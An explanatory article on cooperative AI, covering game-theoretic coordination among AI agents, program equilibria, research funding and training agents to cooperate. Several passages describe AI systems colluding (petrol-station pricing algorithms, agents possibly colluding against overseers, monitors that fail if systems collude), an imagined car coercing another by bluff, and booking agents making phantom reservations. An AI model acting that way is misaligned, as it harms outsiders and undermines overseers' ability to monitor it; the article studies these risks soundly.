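# Cooperative AI: how many AI systems could coordinate with one another and with human overseers without becoming one central actor

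## What cooperative AI is and what it sets out to do

Cooperative AI is a research programme that studies how people and machines with different interests can find and keep to arrangements that leave them all better off. Researchers named it in 2020. It draws on game theory, economics and political science as much as on machine learning. It has become more important as companies deploy AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal, often with tools and over many steps. Agents that work for different people have begun to interact online, and none of those people controls the outcome alone. The programme also bears on a wider dispute in AI safety about whether advanced AI would be safer as many separate systems or as a single one, and whether many systems could coordinate well without in effect becoming one central actor.

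*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses self-driving cars as its first example of the idea. Car A has to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Car B could make room, and its owner would not mind as long as A keeps crossing and does not stay in front of B. Each car does exactly what its owner wants. But if A cannot credibly promise to keep moving, B's best option is to close the gap, which leaves A stuck with traffic backing up behind it. Improving either car on its own would not help much.

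Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, put numbers on a similar case. Two cars each choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. The autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront 2, but if both cars pick the same road, congestion takes 3 off the value of the autobahn or 2 off the value of the beachfront. The first number in each cell is the first car's payoff:

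| | Second car takes autobahn | Second car takes beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn than on the beachfront, whatever the other car does. It gets 3 rather than 2 if the other car is also on the autobahn, and 6 rather than 0 if the other car is not. So both cars take the autobahn and get 3 each. This is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. But the cars get only 6 in total, and they would get 8 if they split up. Two owners who could rely on each other could easily do better. They could take turns on the autobahn, for an average of 4 each, or the one on the autobahn could pay the other between 1 and 3 to stay away.

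Cooperative AI aims to find such deals and make them hold. Dafoe and colleagues define it as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. This covers two cars at a merge, but also a translation tool that helps two people reach a bargain, or a congestion charge that an AI system helps a city set. The skills involved fall into four groups: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. The definition takes the parties' preferences as given, so whether the first car's owner should care so much about speed is outside its scope.

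This restriction makes it possible to say fairly exactly what would count as an improvement for a given situation and set of parties. That is hard to do for "beneficial AI" or "trustworthy AI", two labels that Dafoe and colleagues wanted to keep separate from their own. But the restriction also means that only the welfare of the parties inside the arrangement counts, and people outside it may lose. Dafoe and colleagues openly acknowledge this in their 2020 paper. Reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust one another, and an agent that can commit itself to a promise can often do the same with a threat.

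### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Much AI safety research concerns the relationship between one AI agent and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Dafoe and colleagues call this problem vertical coordination, because the principal has priority over the agent. It includes alignment research, which tries to make a system's aims match what its principal intends, and work on controlling a system whose aims may not match. Horizontal coordination involves several principals, or the agents acting for them, where nobody has priority and everybody's preferences count. Dafoe and colleagues consider it central to cooperative AI and regard safety and alignment as complementary.

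Solving the vertical problem would not shrink the horizontal one, because a perfectly aligned agent takes its principal's side in every dispute. In the road example, the cars jam the autobahn because each does what is best for its passenger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that aligning agents with different actors cannot prevent conflict if the actors' interests diverge.

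Sourbut and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can be almost total, even when both agents share their principals' preferences exactly and never play badly. They construct games whose only equilibrium loses nearly the whole distance between the best conceivable result (everyone gets their favourite outcome at once) and the worst. One example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If mutual cooperation gives each side 1 point, mutual betrayal gives each 0.01, and a lone betrayer gets 1.01 while the victim gets 0, then betrayal is always better by 0.01. Both agents therefore betray, and each principal gets 0.01 instead of the 1 that mutual cooperation would have given.

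This proves that such games exist, but not how often real agents encounter them. Sourbut and colleagues also split the vertical problem (which they call control) and the horizontal one (cooperation) each into alignment and capability. A car that takes the autobahn although its passenger prefers the sea view has an alignment fault, while one that takes the wrong road because it cannot work out the best route has a capability fault. Likewise, two cars may end up in a jam because both passengers want the autobahn to themselves (alignment) or because the cars plan and communicate poorly (capability). To get a sense of ordinary cases, Sourbut and colleagues varied these four factors separately in randomly generated games with about ten possible outcomes each. The principals' average welfare rose with each factor, and alignment mattered more than capability in these small games. So the horizontal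 problem looks like one source of loss among several, and its size depends heavily on the game.

Sourbut and colleagues show that if agents share their principals' preferences, play flawlessly and cooperate flawlessly, the principals reach an outcome where none of them can gain without another losing. That outcome may not have the highest total welfare, because agents that maximise the sum of their own scores may weigh the principals differently from how a fair accounting would. An agent that scores its principal's wishes on a larger numerical scale pulls the joint plan towards that principal. Having each agent obey its own principal therefore does not settle how much each principal should count.

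### Mixed motives and three ways to fail

The road game is a mixed-motive situation, where the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both cars benefit from avoiding the jam, but each does better if the other gives way. Such situations fall between pure common interest, as when an owner tells two robots to move a table together, and pure conflict, as in chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and there is nothing to cooperate about.

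Dafoe and colleagues argue that pure conflict is rare. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each, counting only how each player ranks the four outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With a third player, some pair will nearly always have a reason to team up, if only against the third. This count doesn't show how often each kind of game arises in real situations, but Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is relatively rare there too. Yet machine learning's best-known successes had been in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, which are games of pure conflict. Using keywords as a rough guide, Dafoe and colleagues found that about 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers (in reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and reward) were to work on pure conflict, compared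 with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. A large part of the case for a new research programme was that AI researchers had focused too much on such games.

The possible failures in the other games depend on the agents' goals and on whether anyone outside the game wants them to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and most later work uses their terms.

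Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two language models had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. One was trained on American rules (pull over to the right) and the other on Indian ones (pull over to the left), and they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Both specially trained models were competent by the standards of their own training, and both had the same goal of letting the vehicle through. The researchers set up the conflict deliberately, so the results illustrate how miscoordination can happen but don't predict how often it would happen on real roads.

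Conflict is a failure to cooperate that arises because goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the term more broadly than usual, for any result of a mixed-motive situation that could have been better for someone and worse for nobody. This includes wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake. In their most everyday example, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is convenient for the user, but it would make booking tables unworkable if everyone had such an assistant.

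Collusion is cooperation that harms others. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins over wholesale prices rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors, at drivers' expense. This can happen without developers intending it, because an algorithm can learn that high prices are profitable when a rival's algorithm keeps its prices high too. The 2020 paper listed collusion as a possible downside of cooperative AI. Collusion is also a problem for AI safety, because several proposals for keeping advanced AI in check have one system test or monitor another, and they work only if the two do not collude.

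Miscoordination, conflict and collusion call for different remedies. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, treats miscoordination as a failure by agents to reach their own objectives, which common standards and better error handling can reduce. On the same account, conflict and collusion result from agents pursuing their objectives successfully, and no communication standard removes the incentive. The argument assumes agents that maximise some measure of utility, which fits a pricing algorithm more closely than a chatbot, but the distinction holds without that assumption. One consequence, which Hammond and colleagues point out, is that more capable agents will probably miscoordinate less, while conflict and collusion may get worse.

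### Three questions inside the word "distributed"

People who prefer many AI systems to one often say they want "distributed" AI. The word conflates how many systems there are, how many principals they serve, and how many developers build them.

A retailer might run a thousand purchasing agents and be the only principal for all of them. If two of the agents bid against each other for the same pallet of goods, the company loses money, notices, and changes their instructions, which it can do because they all answer to it. Hammond and colleagues list sensible engineering reasons for using many agents: parts of a job may have to happen at once in different places, the whole task may be too complex for a single agent, and if one agent fails the others can carry on. None of these reasons is about spreading power. For anyone outside the company, a thousand agents pursuing its plan concentrate decisions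 about as much as one large system would.

If the same thousand agents served a thousand households instead, there would be a thousand principals, and nobody could instruct all the agents to stop bidding against one another. The coordination problem would then be horizontal. Any argument that many systems would check one another's power has to assume at least several principals, since the retailer's agents have no reason to check the retailer.

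However, the households may all have rented their agents from the same developer. Training a leading model is very expensive but copying it is cheap, so, as Hammond and colleagues note, the cost of one training run can be spread over millions of instances. That makes a world of many principals and few developers quite likely, and its agents would be less varied than they appear. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), citing experiments by the AI company Anthropic, reports that agents which share a model tend to make similar choices, so a mistake by one is likely to be repeated by many others. But agents derived from the same model may also find it easier to predict one another. In a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy, an agent might reason that the copy will choose as it does, and therefore cooperate. Whether this cooperation is good depends on what the agents are cooperating on, as in the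 petrol station example.

There can also be fewer AI systems than principals. If a city lets one AI system direct all its traffic, that system has hundreds of thousands of principals, and the two passengers who both want the autobahn are still in conflict. Somebody has to decide whose journey the system should treat as more important. Using a single system can save people from having to bargain with each other, but the gains still have to be divided, and whoever decides how to divide them on the users' behalf has a good deal of power over them.

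### From a workshop paper to a funding call

Dafoe and colleagues wrote a first draft of their paper in August 2019 and finished it in December 2020 for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Most of them worked at the AI company DeepMind. Much of what they wanted to study was already being studied under other names, such as multi-agent systems and mechanism design (designing rules that lead self-interested parties to do what the designer wants). They described the new programme as a bet that researchers in these areas would make more progress by discussing a common problem with one another and with social scientists. They also wanted a name that made the social purpose clear, unlike "game theory".

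In May 2021 six researchers, four of whom had co-written the earlier paper, made the case to a wider audience in a commentary in *Nature*. They thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, so people would have to work on it deliberately, according to the University of Waterloo's summary, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity for this work, with $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit then called the Center on Emerging Risk Research and now called Macroscopic Ventures. The foundation's first major grant, according to its *Announcements*, was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that works on game theory for advanced AI agents.

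The Cooperative AI Foundation worried from early on that it might fund the wrong skills, since an agent that understands others well can use that understanding to deceive them. The foundation therefore says it favours "differential progress", meaning research that advances skills that raise welfare in many settings faster than skills that are equally useful for manipulation or threats. This policy is reasonable but hard to apply, because the abilities to understand others and to make commitments fall into both categories.

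The foundation's aims have widened since it was founded to improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI. In *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), an advertisement for its first chief executive, the foundation spoke of being able to "understand and control the extent to which those AI systems cooperate", which could include preventing collusion. It added that advanced agents are entering society much sooner than its founders expected, and that even its basic understanding of what cooperative AI means may have to change. Brigit Goebelbecker, previously at the UK AI Security Institute, took up the post in October 2026, as announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026).

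On June 11, 2026 the foundation launched a joint call for research proposals, worth up to $10 million, with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports it. Google DeepMind's main reason, given in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), was that millions of agents "built by different organizations" will soon communicate, negotiate and trade with one another, while most safety evaluations still examine one model at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, added that market forces will solve some of the problems but not others. This seems right, because the retailer has a strong incentive to stop its own agents from getting in one another's way but very little incentive to spend money on helping other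 organizations' agents get along.

The call's conditions follow from that reasoning. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* selects projects partly on whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Companies may join a project but not lead one. Grants run for one or two years and are capped at $1 million each, so the budget could fund ten of the largest projects or about thirty smaller ones. The funders expected to name the recipients in autumn 2026.

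The call concerns interactions between agents that different actors deploy, which are only beginning to appear. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that most current cases involve teams of agents under one principal, like the retailer's thousand. Researchers who want to study interactions between different actors' agents will often have to create them first, so one of the call's four priorities is realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces. The others are the behaviour of large networks of agents, the protocols by which agents establish identity, reputation and commitments, and methods for overseeing whole populations of agents.

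The foundation names three papers that inspired the call. One is the report by Hammond and colleagues. Google DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* treats networks of cooperating agents as a possible source of danger. It considers the possibility that general capability will arise from many narrower agents working together, a "patchwork AGI", and asks what that would mean for safety. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* instead treats such networks as a safeguard, arguing that secure contracts among agents, made at scale and without intermediaries, could preserve pluralism.

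## The skills that cooperation needs: understanding, communication and commitment

Dafoe and colleagues discuss the skills behind good deals, starting with understanding, then communication, then commitment. They introduce each with a small game in which the earlier skills are not enough. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

### Understanding

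Two researchers each decide whether to work on problem C or problem D.

| | Second researcher picks C | Second researcher picks D |
|---|---|---|
| First researcher picks C | 1, 1 | -0.1, 0 |
| First researcher picks D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

The second researcher prefers C whatever his colleague does. C gives him 1 if she joins him and 0.5 if she doesn't, while the other problem gives him 0 either way. She is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. If she knows his preferences, she picks C and they each get 1.

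If she doesn't know what he wants, she has to guess the probability p that he will pick C. C is then worth p - 0.1(1 - p) to her and D is worth 1 - p, so she should pick C only if p is above 1.1/2.1, or about 52%. If her guess is slightly lower, she picks D, and if he then picks C, she gets 0 and he gets 0.5. Both lose out only because she misjudged what he wanted.

Dafoe and colleagues use "understanding" broadly, for any behaviour that takes adequate account of consequences, of what others will do, or of the beliefs and preferences behind others' actions. It need not involve deliberate thought. For example, tit for tat is a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It suits how others are likely to react, whether a game theorist wrote it or an evolutionary process produced it.

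Agents usually cannot work out someone's whole strategy from their behaviour, because most games allow far too many strategies. They do better to infer the preferences behind the behaviour, as inverse reinforcement learning tries to do. But people often cannot state their own preferences fully, and when interests conflict they have reason to misstate them. For example, a house buyer will not volunteer her top price to the seller's agent.

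More understanding doesn't always lead to more cooperation. Suppose two players know that they will play a prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth round, so cooperating in the ninth can't win cooperation in the tenth, and so on back to the first. Players who follow this reasoning to the end, and know that the other does too, defect from the first round. Players who follow it for only a few steps may cooperate for most of the game. Dafoe and colleagues also cite experiments in which people gave more to a common pot when they had to decide quickly.

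### Communication

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter: stag | 1, 1 | -1.2, 0 |
| First hunter: hare | 0, -1.2 | 0, 0 |

Here both hunters may know every payoff in the table and still hunt hare. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, but so is both hunting hare, because a hunter who switches to stag alone gets -1.2. If p is the chance that the partner joins, hunting stag has an expected payoff of p - 1.2(1 - p), which is above zero only when p exceeds 1.2/2.2, about 55%. A hunter who thinks the partner has a 50% chance of joining should therefore hunt hare.

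One hunter can solve this by saying "stag". If the partner believes it, the partner's best choice is to hunt stag, which makes stag the speaker's best choice too. The partner also has good reason to believe it, because a hunter who secretly plans to hunt hare gets 0 whatever the partner does, and so gains nothing by lying.

Agents need a shared vocabulary to cooperate. Scuba divers can manage with a few signs that have fixed meanings, but agreeing on a complex contract takes far more common ground. AI agents that train together can develop their own codes, which typically lack features of human language such as building complex meanings out of simpler parts. These codes may work well for the agents, but people will struggle to understand them. Delays in communication can also hinder cooperation. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, some diplomatic messages took more than twelve hours to process,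 and Washington and Moscow set up a hotline afterwards.

Talk is much less useful when each side would like the other to give way. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| First driver goes straight | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

In the game of Chicken, there are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, but each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. Each would announce "I'm going straight" whatever she planned, so the announcement carries no information, and the other driver can always pretend not to have heard it.

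They may end up choosing at random. If the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving is worth q + 0.5(1 - q) and going straight is worth 1.5q. The two are equal when q is one half. In the resulting equilibrium, each driver goes straight half the time, so they crash a quarter of the time. Each gets 0.75 on average, less than the 1 each would get if both swerved.

Some devices make talk more believable even when interests conflict. A good grade in a hard course is evidence of ability because it is hard to fake, and cryptography can let the owner of data share it for one purpose while keeping it otherwise private. But these devices address hidden information, so they don't help the drivers in this game, who both know all the payoffs.

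### Commitment

A driver can end the standoff by visibly making herself unable to swerve. The other driver then chooses between 0.5 for swerving and 0 for crashing, and swerves. The drivers' combined payoff is 2, up from 1.5 when they choose at random. But the driver who swerves gets only 0.5, down from an expected 0.75, so the commitment is also a successful threat.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a commitment can benefit both sides.

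| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 1, 1 | -0.5, 1.5 |
| First player defects | 1.5, -0.5 | 0, 0 |

A player scores 0.5 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, and neither understanding nor communication changes that. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent language models on four similar dilemmas, and every model always defected in the single-round versions.

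One player can secure cooperation by binding herself to cooperate *if and only if* the other does. If he believes her, he gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so he cooperates. This works even if only she makes a commitment and the players meet only once. If she instead bound herself to cooperate no matter what, he would defect and collect 1.5.

Such conditional commitments are hard to make alone, because they bind a person to a pattern of behaviour instead of a single act. People usually make them jointly, by signing contracts. One exception is an agreement among some American states on presidential elections. Each state commits to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states commit to do the same.

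Players who expect to meet again can cooperate without a binding device. Suppose both follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever". The discount factor δ measures how much the next round counts compared with this one, and can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Cooperating throughout gives a player a total payoff of 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 - δ). Defecting now gives 1.5 once and 0 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if 1/(1 - δ) is at least 1.5, which means that δ must be at least 1/3.

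That condition is easy to meet, but Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, warn against relying on it. They note that some games, such as nuclear war, do not repeat, and that cooperation can collapse suddenly. With the payoffs above, the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation at a discount factor of 0.34 but not at 0.32. They cite a model of people on a social network in which a gradual change in conditions takes the group from full cooperation to none.

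### Programs that read one another

People generally need courts, reputations or repeated dealings to make a conditional promise believable. For software, showing the code might be enough. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, starts from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

In another version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once with the same payoffs, each player writes and submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's text as input and returns "cooperate" or "defect". A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would do better by replacing only her own.

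Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Submitting it commits a player to cooperate if and only if the other does. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 1. If one player submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the player who changed gets at most 0. Neither player therefore has a reason to change.

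Tennenholtz proves a more general result. Programs of this type can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach in the game, as long as each player gets at least what she could secure if everyone else did their worst to her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 0, which allows the fair outcome of 1 each but also lopsided ones. For example, the first player's program might cooperate only half the time while the second's always cooperates, with defection as the penalty for any change to the text. The first player then gets 1.25 on average and the second gets 0.25, which the second accepts because refusing would leave her with 0. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so reading code makes good outcomes possible but doesn't determine which outcome the players reach.

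A program that cooperates only with its exact copy is also very fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs will defect if one has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a case where this would matter. Two charitable funds, both run by AI, have $10,000 each. Each fund values a dollar spent on climate change at 2 and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each values the combined $20,000 at 40,000. If both clean their own streets, each gets only 30,000. But if one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000, assuming it cares nothing for the other town. This is a Prisoner's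 Dilemma. The funds' programs would probably differ because each contains code about its own causes, so if each cooperated only with an exact copy of itself, all the money would go to street cleaning.

Testing what the other program does would be better than testing how it is written. A program called FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. If its proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate. FairBot can easily find a proof when its opponent always cooperates.

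When FairBot plays against another FairBot, the two programs cooperate. This is less obvious than it sounds, because each program seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate first, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got it wrong at first.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs. If such a system can prove "if there is a proof of this statement, then the statement is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Levine (2026) applies the theorem to FairBot in *Math for AI safety*. The statement in this case is "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of it, each FairBot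 would eventually find that proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this conditional from the FairBots' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot finds that proof and cooperates.

Barász and colleagues had shown this in 2014 for idealised programs that search through proofs of any length, a search that might never end. Critch's result covers programs that can actually run. His FairBot considers only proofs of up to k characters, and he proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such programs cooperate once k is large enough. The result also holds for any two programs that are "fair", which means roughly that each cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. The two programs can differ in language, comments and internal design, so small differences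 don't prevent cooperation as they do for the exact-copy program.

But Critch does not give a usable figure for "large enough", and Levine lists finding one as an open problem. The search might take too long to be practical. The method also requires programs that someone can prove things about, and today's language models consist of billions of learned numbers. Proof-based cooperation is therefore more convincing as a demonstration that defection isn't inevitable than as a design for the agents companies now deploy.

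Löb's theorem can also lead to unwanted defection. Two programs that each cooperate *unless* they can prove that the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. If there were a proof that both defect, each would find it and defect, so by the same argument as before, such a proof exists. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that intuition can wrongly predict either cooperation or defection between programs that read one another. They conclude that game theory is not yet equipped to study such programs, and list ten open problems. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since determined the outcome of a previously unresolved match-up and formalized the theory so that a computer checks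 every step.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a simpler program that needs no proofs. It cooperates one time in a hundred, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies the resulting move. When two such programs play each other, each simulation may start another, but every step has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so a chain averages a hundred runs. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it. An opponent that always defects gets a payoff of 1.5 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.015, but would get 1 by cooperating.

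This works even if nobody can interpret the opponent's code, so it looks better suited to learned systems. But with three players, each program must simulate two others 99% of the time, so each run starts 1.98 new ones on average and the number of runs grows exponentially. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) call this a "hydra of simulations" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

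Real agents usually won't see all of each other's code. One company might let others query its model without showing them its inner workings, or two agents might know only that they come from the same family of models. Duclaux and colleagues model such partial transparency. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more actual cooperation when more successful programs spread through a simulated population. They see this partly as a warning, because the cooperating agents might be colluding against their human overseers.

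### Agents that people can copy, simulate or inspect

Conitzer and Oesterheld propose rebuilding parts of game theory for AI agents, which differ from people in these ways. Their motivating example is a game in which the agents' goals barely conflict. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as the worse part. Each agent receives a payoff equal to the quality of the service, and the agent that chose the lower quality gets a bonus of 4 (2 each if they tie).

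If both choose 7, each gets 9. But if one agent drops to 6, it gets 10, and the other then does better by dropping to 5. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2 each. The quality of the service, which is all that people care about in this example, falls from 7 to 0. With a longer scale of qualities, this can happen even when the agents' goals are arbitrarily close to the people's.

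One possible way to avoid mutual defection is the reasoning already mentioned for near-copies, which may cooperate because each expects the other to choose as it does. Suppose two near-copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma above make the same choice with probability r. Each can then expect 1.5r - 0.5 if it cooperates and 1.5 - 1.5r if it defects. By this reckoning, cooperation is better when r exceeds two thirds, so the copy doesn't have to be very exact.

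Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agent should reason this way. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would give the agent most reason to expect a good outcome, so it favours cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, so it recommends defecting, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. The dispute matters more for software than for people because software is more likely to meet a copy of itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that philosophers have given little guidance on how to build a learning agent that follows either theory, and they want researchers to study which training methods lead to which behaviour. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that language models can become more cooperative when they receive a single score for how similar the other player is to them.

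A player can benefit from being simulated, because simulation can give it a selfish reason to be trustworthy. In the trust game, one player can send $10 to another. The amount triples on the way, and the receiver can then send some of the $30 back. The receiver has no selfish reason to return anything, so a sender who expects this sends nothing. But suppose the sender can first simulate the receiver, and the receiver can't tell whether it is in the simulation. If the receiver has a fixed policy of keeping the money, the simulation reveals this and the sender keeps the $10, whereas a policy of returning $15 leaves the receiver with $15.

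The calculation is harder if simulation is only a possibility. Suppose the sender is equally likely to run one simulation before the real exchange or to run none. When the receiver acts, what probability should it assign to there being no simulation? Some philosophers answer 1/2, because the receiver has learned nothing that changes the original odds. Others answer 1/3, because a sender who simulates creates two moments of acting, one simulated and one real, while a sender who doesn't creates only one. Roughly, agents that follow causal decision theory decide well if they answer 1/3, and those that follow evidential decision theory decide well if they answer 1/2. A designer who pairs either theory with the wrong answer could build an agent that makes systematically bad decisions.

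Being open to inspection could also help agents disarm. Two rivals can take turns giving up harmful options, each checking that the other has done so before taking its next step. Programmers could add code that rules out these options. Disarming this way doesn't always lead to a good outcome, and working out whether it can is computationally hard in general.

All of these approaches allow several equilibria, and agents may not find the good ones. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite experiments in which standard learning algorithms settled on mutual defection, both in repeated games and in games between programs that read each other's code, even though cooperative equilibria were available. This seems to be the most serious gap in the theory. The theory shows that cooperative programs exist and would be stable, but it mostly assumes that sensible designers will choose them and explains much less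 about how an agent could arrive at one by itself.

### The same skills used against others

Conitzer's slides, *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, include an imagined conversation between two self-driving cars. The first asks whether the second car's occupant would take over and pull aside if the first tailgated it. The second declines to say, so the first assumes the answer is yes and tells it to move. When the second accuses it of bluffing, the first asks whether it wants to take that chance. To bully the second car, the first uses its understanding of that car, clear communication and something close to a commitment.

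Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as trying to get something from someone through threats or force, and they accept that it draws on the same skills as cooperation. An agent that knows what others want and fear also knows their weak points, and one that learns to send messages others believe can send false ones too. Advice to people raises the same problem. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer compares someone who asks how to upset a coworker with someone who asks what a hostile coworker might say, in order to prepare. Conitzer and colleagues proved that an assistant whose advice does not depend on who is asking cannot give well-meaning people the greatest possible help without also giving it to some ill-meaning people.

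Even without threats, cooperation can harm the people it leaves out, as the German petrol stations' pricing algorithms harmed drivers. Interest groups can work together to extract money from everyone else, and a more united country may be more dangerous to its rivals. Societies therefore forbid some kinds of cooperation, such as price-fixing between firms or sharing answers in an exam.

Cooperation often depends on the coercive part of these skills, so removing that part would not work. The threat can be permanent defection, or the "otherwise defect" in a program that cooperates only with its copy. People who sign a contract deliberately accept that they can be punished if they break it.

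Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless expect large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argue that cooperation directly benefits those who take part, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train hard end up about equally matched. They add that larger cooperative groups have tended to outdo smaller, more predatory ones in both biological evolution and human history.

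The argument about cancelling out looks the weakest. It requires all sides to gain the skills at about the same rate, and Dafoe and colleagues say it fits best where coercion only transfers wealth without destroying anything. In Chicken, the gains don't cancel out when both drivers become able to commit themselves. If both commit to going straight before learning of the other's commitment, they crash for certain, instead of a quarter of the time as before. If commitments are visible at once, each driver has a reason to commit first. Dafoe and colleagues reply that mutual deterrence has made nuclear powers more careful with one another, which is true so far but depends on leaders having time to notice a threat and back down.

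The main suggestion is to look for skills that favour cooperation over coercion. Simple communication may be one, since an agent can ignore a channel that only harms it. Trusted mediators, reputation systems, norms against lying and hardware that can verify what an agent observed may make honesty easier without making deception easier.

For commitment, they suggest favouring devices that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, over devices that one party can use alone. The games above support this. Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma would sign a contract to cooperate, so requiring consent doesn't prevent cooperation there, while no driver in Chicken would agree to be the one who swerves without getting something in return. Unfortunately, programs that read one another don't need everyone's consent, because each owner writes her own. An owner who can publish a believable "I cooperate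 if you do" can just as easily publish "I never swerve".

Dafoe and colleagues also ask for test environments that measure how inclined agents are to coerce others. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes testing the separate capabilities and tendencies behind cooperative behaviour instead of the behaviour itself, on the grounds that researchers who see an agent cooperate in an experiment can predict little about what it would do elsewhere unless they know why it cooperated.

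## Training and testing AI systems to cooperate

Developers usually train and test AI systems in settings that do not react to them. A language model first learns from a fixed collection of text. Its developer then adjusts it, often using a fixed reward model (a second network that scores its answers), and tests it on a fixed set of questions. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, call this approach solipsistic because it treats other agents as a fixed part of the environment. They argue that a system built this way is unlikely to cooperate, however capable it becomes, because people, institutions and other AI systems will adapt to it once it is in use.

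### A world that reacts

Their opening example is set on a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three rival AI booking systems have learned to make phantom bookings, because this gets their users more confirmed seats. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms treat the phantom bookings as real demand. Although every system does what its designers asked, fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, prices surge for tables that nobody can get, and hundreds of people cannot eat out.

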